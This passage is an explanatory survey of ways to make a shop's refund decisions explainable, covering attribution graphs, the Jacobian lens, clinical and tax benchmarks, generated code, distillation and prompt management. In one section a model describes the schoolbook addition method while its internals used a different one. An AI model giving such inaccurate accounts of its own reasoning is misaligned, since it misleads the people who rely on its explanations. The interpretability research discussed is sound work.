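3. They remove features that have little influence on the output and group similar ones by hand. Removing nine-tenths of them typically reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
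4. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer differently from the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it did use the intermediate step. The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, which suggests that the model used a shortcut as well.

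### How a model added 36 and 59

The same researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The graph contained no such procedure. Instead, the model estimated the size of the answer and worked out its last digit in parallel. One group of features made the estimate by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave about 92. Another group dealt only with the last digits. It included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised table and leads to "the answer ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

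Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features in the model. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the same tens digit as before and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. So the interventions confirm that the model handles the last digit separately from the size of the sum, but the graph doesn't predict every result.

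In the addition case, the model's account describes one procedure and the evidence points to a different one, whereas the hint experiments show only that an account left something out. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this happened because nothing in training forced the model's explanation to match its method. The model learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

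### How much does tracing leave out?

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and even in those they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Part of the loss comes from the dictionary, which for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The error nodes that represent the missing part have no labels. In one test, a user asked in scrambled text for malicious software and the model refused. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from, because nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error node.

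Such errors build up quickly when the units are replaced everywhere without corrections. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with a small research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time. They left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence, so this result isn't an average over ordinary text.

Holding the attention fixed causes another gap. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model knew which option was correct. A refund prompt that offers "approve", "refuse" and "escalate" is also a kind of multiple-choice question, so its graph could omit the step the customer wants explained.

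Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because it could easily miss the calculation that matters.

### Words the model could say but doesn't

More recent work at Anthropic gets readable labels without training a dictionary. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. It measures how a small change in activity at one layer affects the model's final layer, at the current token and later ones, and averages this effect over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J. Leaving out a normalisation step, the lens then calculates:

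word scores = W · J · activity

W is the model's last step, which turns its final activity into a score for every token. The highest-scoring words are the ones the model is inclined, on average, to output now or later when it is in that state. The researchers call such representations *verbalizable*.

Some of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider". When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

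But the verbalizable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity, and many tasks didn't depend on it. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that part of its activity. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in every case, although the word affected only some of the answers.

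So if the lens showed "sympathy" while a model read the hospital message, the manager couldn't conclude that sympathy had affected the decision. To test that, someone would have to remove or swap the pattern and run the model again. The lens may also work poorly for checking whether the model compared 31 days with 30. In another experiment, swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other form.

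### An independent test of feature graphs

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, though Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers at several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested a basic assumption of attribution graphs on small open models.

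Many dictionaries keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose a dictionary keeps two, and the scores are 0.90 for lateness, 0.50 for illness and 0.48 for gift. Suppressing an earlier feature lowers the illness score by 0.05. Gift now ranks second, so the dictionary sets illness to zero, and gift rises from zero to 0.48. A standard graph instead predicts that illness will fall to 0.45.

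Li found that this kind of change is common. In 74% to 89% of cases across five pairs of public dictionaries, suppressing one feature changed which features the next layer's dictionary selected. He then made a corrected graph that repeats the selection, which reduced the median error on one pair from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

The corrected graph was worse at predicting the model's output, although the correction should have improved this too. Li tested it by looking at whether the model prefers the verb form that agrees with the subject. The features that entered or left the selection implied a bigger change in the model's activity than actually took place. Part of what the graph tracked therefore came from the dictionary rather than the model.

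The problem may be smaller in Anthropic's transcoder, because the models Li tested are tiny by current standards and the transcoder gives each feature its own threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether dictionaries are needed, arguing that a small share of the ordinary units can account for a behaviour. Using these units would avoid the reconstruction error, but people would still have to work out what each unit does.

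### Compared with a program trace

An attribution graph looks a little like the execution trace of a program, but it gives much weaker support for an explanation:

| | Program trace | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One run, though the code covers every input | One output token for one prompt |
| Completeness | Every step the program took | Some of the features; attention and error nodes unexplained |
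| Labour | Automatic, though finding the relevant lines can be slow | One to two hours for an expert when it works, plus testing |
| Causal test | Change a fact or a line and run it again | Change features and run the model again; results match the graph only roughly |

The difference in scope matters most. A programmer who finds the line of code that caused one customer's refusal can tell from it who else will be refused, whereas a graph covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across all prompts, but found them hard to understand except in narrow areas such as addition. If the shop made 1,000 decisions a week, an expert would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to work through the graphs for one week, even if the method always worked.

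The causal tests also have a weakness that rerunning a program doesn't, because they may put the model in states that its training didn't prepare it for. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution method faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions and training has prepared the model for the states those interventions create. In the addition tests, the researchers set features to the opposite of their normal values, which may never happen with ordinary text. An odd result like 91 could therefore come from the intervention itself.

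Still, a graph can reveal intermediate steps, such as Texas or the last digit of a sum. Shapley values can't do this, because they only divide the output among the inputs.

### Have internal findings predicted behaviour on new inputs?

The addition feature provides good evidence that they can. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was using the same table entry. Their account of the feature, based on simple sums, correctly predicted the effect of changing it in a very different text.

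Gurnee and colleagues made the bolder prediction that, if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it acts there. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations too, although they hadn't trained it on good behaviour there. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that the training worked for the reason they gave.

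However, these results predict what happens when researchers alter a model, or how its behaviour will shift in general. The shop needs to know which of tomorrow's requests an unaltered model will get wrong. A finding about one request may not apply to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no single feature was active in all 12. Likewise, a feature that explains one refusal may well be absent from another that looks the same to the manager.

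A fairer test would compare two groups of people forecasting a model's decisions, one using its internal features and the other using only its past answers. The first group would have to do clearly better to justify the extra work. For now, the manager will learn more from sending the model test requests. If it refuses some and approves others for no visible reason, an expert with access to the weights could then look for a specific difference.

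## What happens when the three do the same task, or are combined?

The shop could settle part of its choice by testing a set of rules, a trained model and a prompted model on the same past requests. The closest published experiments come from medicine, where researchers want to turn doctors' free-text notes into data. That task is much like reading a customer's message, but it doesn't include deciding what to do next.

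### Three methods on the same medical notes

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) used 773 notes from Japanese clinics, in which doctors had marked the symptoms mentioned, when the illness began and what was recorded about vaccination. The researchers kept 151 notes for testing and used the rest to build three kinds of system. The first used text patterns that doctors wrote for each item. The second was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, given a prompt with 18 solved examples. The third was Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion weights, fine-tuned on the marked notes.

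They scored each system with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of reported items that are correct) with *recall* (the share of real items that the system reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if ten notes mention a fever and a system reports eight fevers, six of them real, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67.

| Item | Rules | Prompted Claude | Fine-tuned Gemma |
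|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, muscle or joint pain | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.926 |
| Respiratory symptoms | 0.892 | 0.936 | 0.938 |
| Vaccination | 0.437 | 0.755 | 0.836 |
| Date the illness began | 0.168 | 0.895 | 0.957 |
| Average of all nine categories | 0.685 | 0.875 | 0.906 |

The rules did nearly as well as the models where most doctors use the same few words. The rules failed on dates, because a doctor may write "yesterday morning", which gives a date only when combined with the day of the visit. The gap between Claude and Gemma could easily be due to chance. Many of the models' errors came from lists that end in a single negation, such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative", which even experts may read differently.

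About four-fifths of the test notes mentioned COVID-19. On the other 31, Claude's score fell from 0.886 to 0.735 and the rules' score fell from 0.702 to 0.605, but Gemma's hardly changed. The sample is small, but these drops are a reason for the shop to test unusual requests separately.

Rules can also beat a trained model. In *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records*, Dong, Delange and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to classify sentences from a French hospital by whether they said that a patient had a certain condition: text patterns, a prompted open model called Mixtral, and CamemBERT, a French language model that they fine-tuned. Only 22 of their first 991 labelled sentences reported the lung disease COPD, and CamemBERT detected none of the COPD reports in testing. After they labelled another 11,128 sentences, including 366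 more reports of COPD, its F1 for the disease was 0.99.

For a family history of cancer, however, even the larger collection had only seven positive sentences. The rules averaged 0.94 on this condition and CamemBERT 0.73. This comparison may favour the rules, because all seven sentences came from the part of the collection that keyword rules had helped to select. But an expert who knows the usual phrases plausibly needs fewer examples than a training procedure that has to find them.

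CamemBERT did best on conditions with plenty of examples, and Mixtral generally came in between. CamemBERT mistakenly classified one note about untreated diabetes as saying that the patient didn't have diabetes. In that note, the French "non" came straight after the abbreviation for the disease.

A third comparison, *Automated Extraction of Fluoropyrimidine Treatment and Treatment-Related Toxicities from Clinical Notes* (Wu, Kreider and colleagues, 2025), looked for side effects of cancer drugs. In the preprint, rules scored 0.858, the deep network BERT 0.839 and logistic regression 0.937. A small prompted model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, scored a perfect 1.000 after the researchers used an error analysis to improve its prompt, but the journal version lowered its score to 0.965. The test set was only a fifth of 236 notes, so a few notes could change the ranking.

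#### What these comparisons didn't measure

These studies show how often each method was right, but not how consistent or explainable it was. Dong and colleagues report how much scores varied between different parts of the data, but not between repeated runs on the same sentence. Yoshihara and colleagues told the model in their prompt not to give explanations. Wu and colleagues asked for an explanation with every answer, but their F1 scores cover only the answers.

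Consistency matters most for prompted models because their answers can change from run to run. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, researchers asked GPT-5-mini to rate each possible source of bias in published studies five times. It gave the same rating all five times in 62% of 1,019 cases. The figure was about 90% for some kinds of bias and 32% for one. Using the most common of the five ratings made little difference to accuracy, so inconsistency wasn't the main cause of the errors.

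### A model extracts the facts and code applies the policy

The shop doesn't have to use one method for the whole job. Suppose the manager decides that customers who were in hospital get ten extra days. A prompted model reads the message and fills in two fields, `hospital` and `unopened`, with true or false. The order record supplies `days`, and code does the rest:

```
limit = 40 if hospital else 30
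if days <= limit and unopened:
    decision = "approve"
else:
    decision = "refuse"
```

For the customer who returns her item on day 31, the program approves the request if the model sets both fields to true. If the model misses the hospital stay, the program refuses it.

The unpredictable step is now the model's reading of the message. A customer can still lie about having been in hospital, but she can't get a refund on day 41, whatever she writes. The code also limits how many decisions the model's mistakes can affect. Suppose the model gets `hospital` wrong in 4% of messages, and 5% of requests arrive between day 31 and day 40 (invented figures). The field can change the decision only for those requests, so if the error rate is the same whenever a request arrives, these mistakes cause a wrong decision in at most 0.2% of all requests.

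This design also makes a refusal easier to explain and challenge. The shop can tell the customer that her request came on day 31 and that it had no record of a hospital stay. It may not be able to say why the model missed the stay, but she can point to the sentence in her message that mentions it, and staff can correct the field.

However, the manager has to decide in advance which facts matter. A customer whose father has just died gets no extra time, because the program has no field for that. A customer whose child was in hospital may get it, depending on how the model interprets the field. The manager could add a field for other serious circumstances and have the code send those requests to her staff.

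#### Evidence from tax cases

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested a similar design on 100 invented tax cases. They compared three ways of calculating what a person owed:

- The model read the law and the case and gave the answer directly.
- The model translated the relevant law and the facts into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, and the computer ran it.
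- People had already translated the law into Prolog, so the model only had to translate the facts. It also saw five similar cases with correct translations.

If a program failed to run, the researchers counted the case as unanswered.

| Method | GPT-4.1: right / wrong / unanswered | GPT-5: right / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48 / 52 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
| Model translates law and facts | 39 / 31 / 30 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
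| People translate law, model translates facts | 87 / 8 / 5 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

The last design did best with both models, but it also needed the most human work, and the researchers warn against comparing it directly with the others. The solved examples probably helped, along with the human-written rules. The researchers used a version of the law that its editors had made unambiguous, but real returns policies are often ambiguous.

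Even when the rules are correct, a single wrong fact can make a tax bill wrong by a large amount. Jurayj and colleagues estimated what each system's mistakes would cost, counting overpaid tax, penalties for large underpayments, and $270 for each unanswered case. With human-written rules, GPT-5's nine wrong answers would have cost about $230 in total, and GPT-4.1's eight about $23,000.

One safeguard is to accept an answer only if two methods agree. When GPT-4.1's direct answer had to match the answer from the human-written rules, the system got 47 cases right and none wrong, but left 53 unanswered. With only 47 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. A shop that did this would get safer automatic decisions, but its staff would have to handle more than half the cases.

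Code can also check the reasons that people or models give. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) compares the reasons in official letters about CalFresh, California's food benefit, with a coded version of the eligibility rules. The shop could check its refusal letters the same way, which would catch a letter citing a 14-day limit that doesn't exist. However, a reason could pass the check even if it wasn't what led to the decision.

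### A model writes the program once

The shop could ask a prompted model to write the refund program and then run that program unchanged, instead of consulting the model about every request. The model might write a different program on another day, but that unpredictability ends once the program is written. The manager can test the program before the first customer arrives and keep using it.

*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) describes a system of this kind for assessing company founders. A language model writes the rules, which then run as ordinary Python functions. Each rule always gives the same result for the same input, and the number of calls to the model doesn't grow with the number of founders.

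The strongest evidence that this can improve accuracy comes from US tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate the forms and their official instructions into a program with a separate function for each line of a form. When the program's result differed from a worked example, the model rewrote the function responsible. The researchers then tested the finished program on returns that accountants had written and the model hadn't seen.

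When GPT-6 filled in the returns directly, it got 38% of them completely right, or 66% if it could search the web. The program it wrote in one attempt got 95% right, and 100% after repairs. Judging by the percentages, there were 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap in accuracy is too large to be explained by that difference.

A model's first program was sometimes less accurate than its direct answers. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% right when it answered directly with web search, 52.5% with its first program, and 95% with a version it had debugged using test results. Debugging could also reduce accuracy. On forms for the previous tax year, GPT-6's one-attempt program was right on every return, but the version from repeated debugging was right on only 86.3%.

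A program's mistakes have a pattern that people can find. In one of GPT-5.5's programs, the function for line 35a, which calculates the refund, was wrong. That made every return with a refund wrong but didn't affect the others. This is a serious fault for taxpayers, but someone who knows about it can predict exactly which returns will be wrong and correct them all by fixing one function.

#### Does generated code restore explainability?

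When a model writes the refund program, a programmer can trace a refusal through the code just as if a person had written it. *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System* (2025) argues that a hospital can likewise use a language model while developing medical software and still end up with transparent rules.

But a trace is useful only if someone can follow it, and Han and colleagues' tax program has more than 10,000 lines. Its structure helps, because someone who doubts a number can compare the function for that line of the form with the official instruction. Han and colleagues measured whether the program was correct, but not whether an accountant or a programmer could follow it. In Ko and Myers' experiment, most people using an ordinary debugger couldn't find the code they were looking for in a human-written program. There is little reason to expect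 generated code of the same size to be easier.

Readers may also trust generated code too much. Stoica and colleagues list it among their examples of failures, because it can look plausible while giving wrong results, calling libraries that don't exist or leaving security holes. They recommend thorough tests, but tests reach only part of a large program. In Han and colleagues' work, the worked examples used for repairs ran 93% of the lines on the forms but only 44% of the branches. The final test returns ran about 73%, so a program could get every one of them right and still contain mistakes in the part they didn't run.

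Formal proof can cover those branches too. Han and colleagues picked 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 and used Claude Code, a programming tool, to try to prove that each always gave the same result as a trusted version. It succeeded for 43 and found inputs on which the other seven differed from the trusted version. Claude's function was wrong in six of those cases. In the seventh, the trusted version was wrong, because it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

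This result is encouraging for checking generated code, since the proofs exposed faults on both sides. But the method needs a trusted version to compare with, and a shop that had one wouldn't need the model to write another. The manager could instead write down a few properties, such as never approving a request after day 40, and ask for proofs that the code satisfies them.

Even a proven program may contain choices that nobody made. Suppose the manager asks a model to write code that approves reasonable requests and stops abuse, and the program includes this line:

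```
if refunds_last_year > 3: decision = "refuse"
```

Anyone can see what the line of code does, predict whom it will affect and tell a customer that her fourth refund counted against her. But if she asks why the limit is three, the shop has no answer. The manager could ask a human programmer where the number came from, but the model's answer to that question may not be the real reason. *RuleChef* (2026), which uses language models to produce rules that people can edit, warns that the model's biases may also enter the rules.

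So generated code lets the manager tell which steps ran and which facts mattered, but it doesn't include a reason for each rule. She can supply one only by reading the rule and deciding whether she agrees with it, which is much easier with 20 lines of code than with 10,000.

### A small model trained on a large model's answers

The shop could also record a large prompted model's decisions on 10,000 past requests and use them as labels to train a small task-specific model. Researchers call this *distillation*. The small model is cheaper to run, and the shop can keep it on its own computers, where no supplier can change it.

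The large model's unpredictability then affects the labels instead of the daily decisions. In the earlier invented example, a prompted model refused the hospital request 70% of the time. A small model trained on many such answers would learn roughly that proportion. If the shop always took the small model's most likely decision, every customer in that position would be refused. The decisions would be consistent only because training had turned the large model's most common answer into a fixed rule.

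If the small model has three weights, the manager can read that rule. She could see, for example, that a mention of illness hardly raises the score. The weights still wouldn't explain why the large model gave illness so little importance, and they would leave out any distinctions the large model made that three weights can't express.

Distillation can also improve one ability while damaging another. Jurayj and colleagues tested some models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller models on text from its large R1 model. When answering tax cases directly, Llama 3.3 got 9 right out of 100 and its distilled version got 43, while R1 itself got 74. But when people had translated the law and the models only had to translate the facts, Llama's score fell from 70 to 29 after distillation. A distilled version of another model, Qwen2.5, improved slightly on the same task, so the damage isn't inevitable.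 These are general-purpose models, not refund classifiers, but the results are a good reason for the shop to test its small model on the exact job it will do.

### Prompts with contracts, tests and compiled wording

If the shop keeps using a prompted model every day, it can at least manage the prompt as carefully as a program. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) distinguishes *prompt engineering*, in which someone tries out wordings and reads the replies, from *programmatic prompting*, in which each prompt has an owner, a version history, a written contract and tests it must pass before use.

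The contract describes the expected input and output, and how often the output has to be right. One of Dingler's examples is a prompt for summarising support tickets and rating their severity. At least 99.5% of the replies must have the right format, and at least 97% of the ratings must agree with written criteria on a set of 114 tickets.

Such a contract lets developers tell whether a new version is worse, but it is much weaker than a proof. If a prompt gets 111 of 114 randomly chosen tickets right, its true success rate could be from about 92% to 99%. Each test run also costs money because it calls the model, whereas most tests of ordinary code are practically free. Dingler thinks this is why many companies test their prompts too little.

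A version history can show when and why a system's behaviour changed. In May 2025, an unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. The company responded by publishing its prompts and requiring a review of every change. A record of prompt changes shows which edit caused the problem, but not how the model turned the new wording into political replies.

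#### When software writes the prompt

DSPy, a programming framework for language models, can write the final wording of a prompt for the developer. She describes the inputs and outputs of each step, and provides examples and a way to score the results. The software then tries different instructions and keeps those that score best. Dingler compares this to compiling a program, since the developer can keep the description and generate new wording whenever the model changes.

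For the shop, the description might list an order record and a message as the input, and "approve", "refuse" or "escalate" as the possible outputs. The examples would be requests that the manager had decided herself. A prompted model still makes the decision, so every request still involves an unpredictable step. The search for wording is also unpredictable, since a second search might find a different prompt. The manager could explain that the shop uses this prompt because it scored best on her examples, but not why one phrase in it works better than another.

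Dingler tried a similar optimiser, GEPA, on eight support tickets, using an open model both to rate the tickets and to rewrite the instruction. The original instruction got six tickets right. The optimiser derived criteria from the examples, and its best instruction got seven right. That one-ticket gain was measured on the same eight tickets that guided the search, so it is very weak evidence that the new instruction would do better on other tickets. The ticket that no version got right was on the border between two ratings, and the written criteria didn't settle which was correct.

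The winning instruction also began with the model's deliberations about how to write it and broke off in the middle of a guideline. A person reading the prompt would have seen the problem at once, but the optimiser kept it because the score depended only on the ratings.
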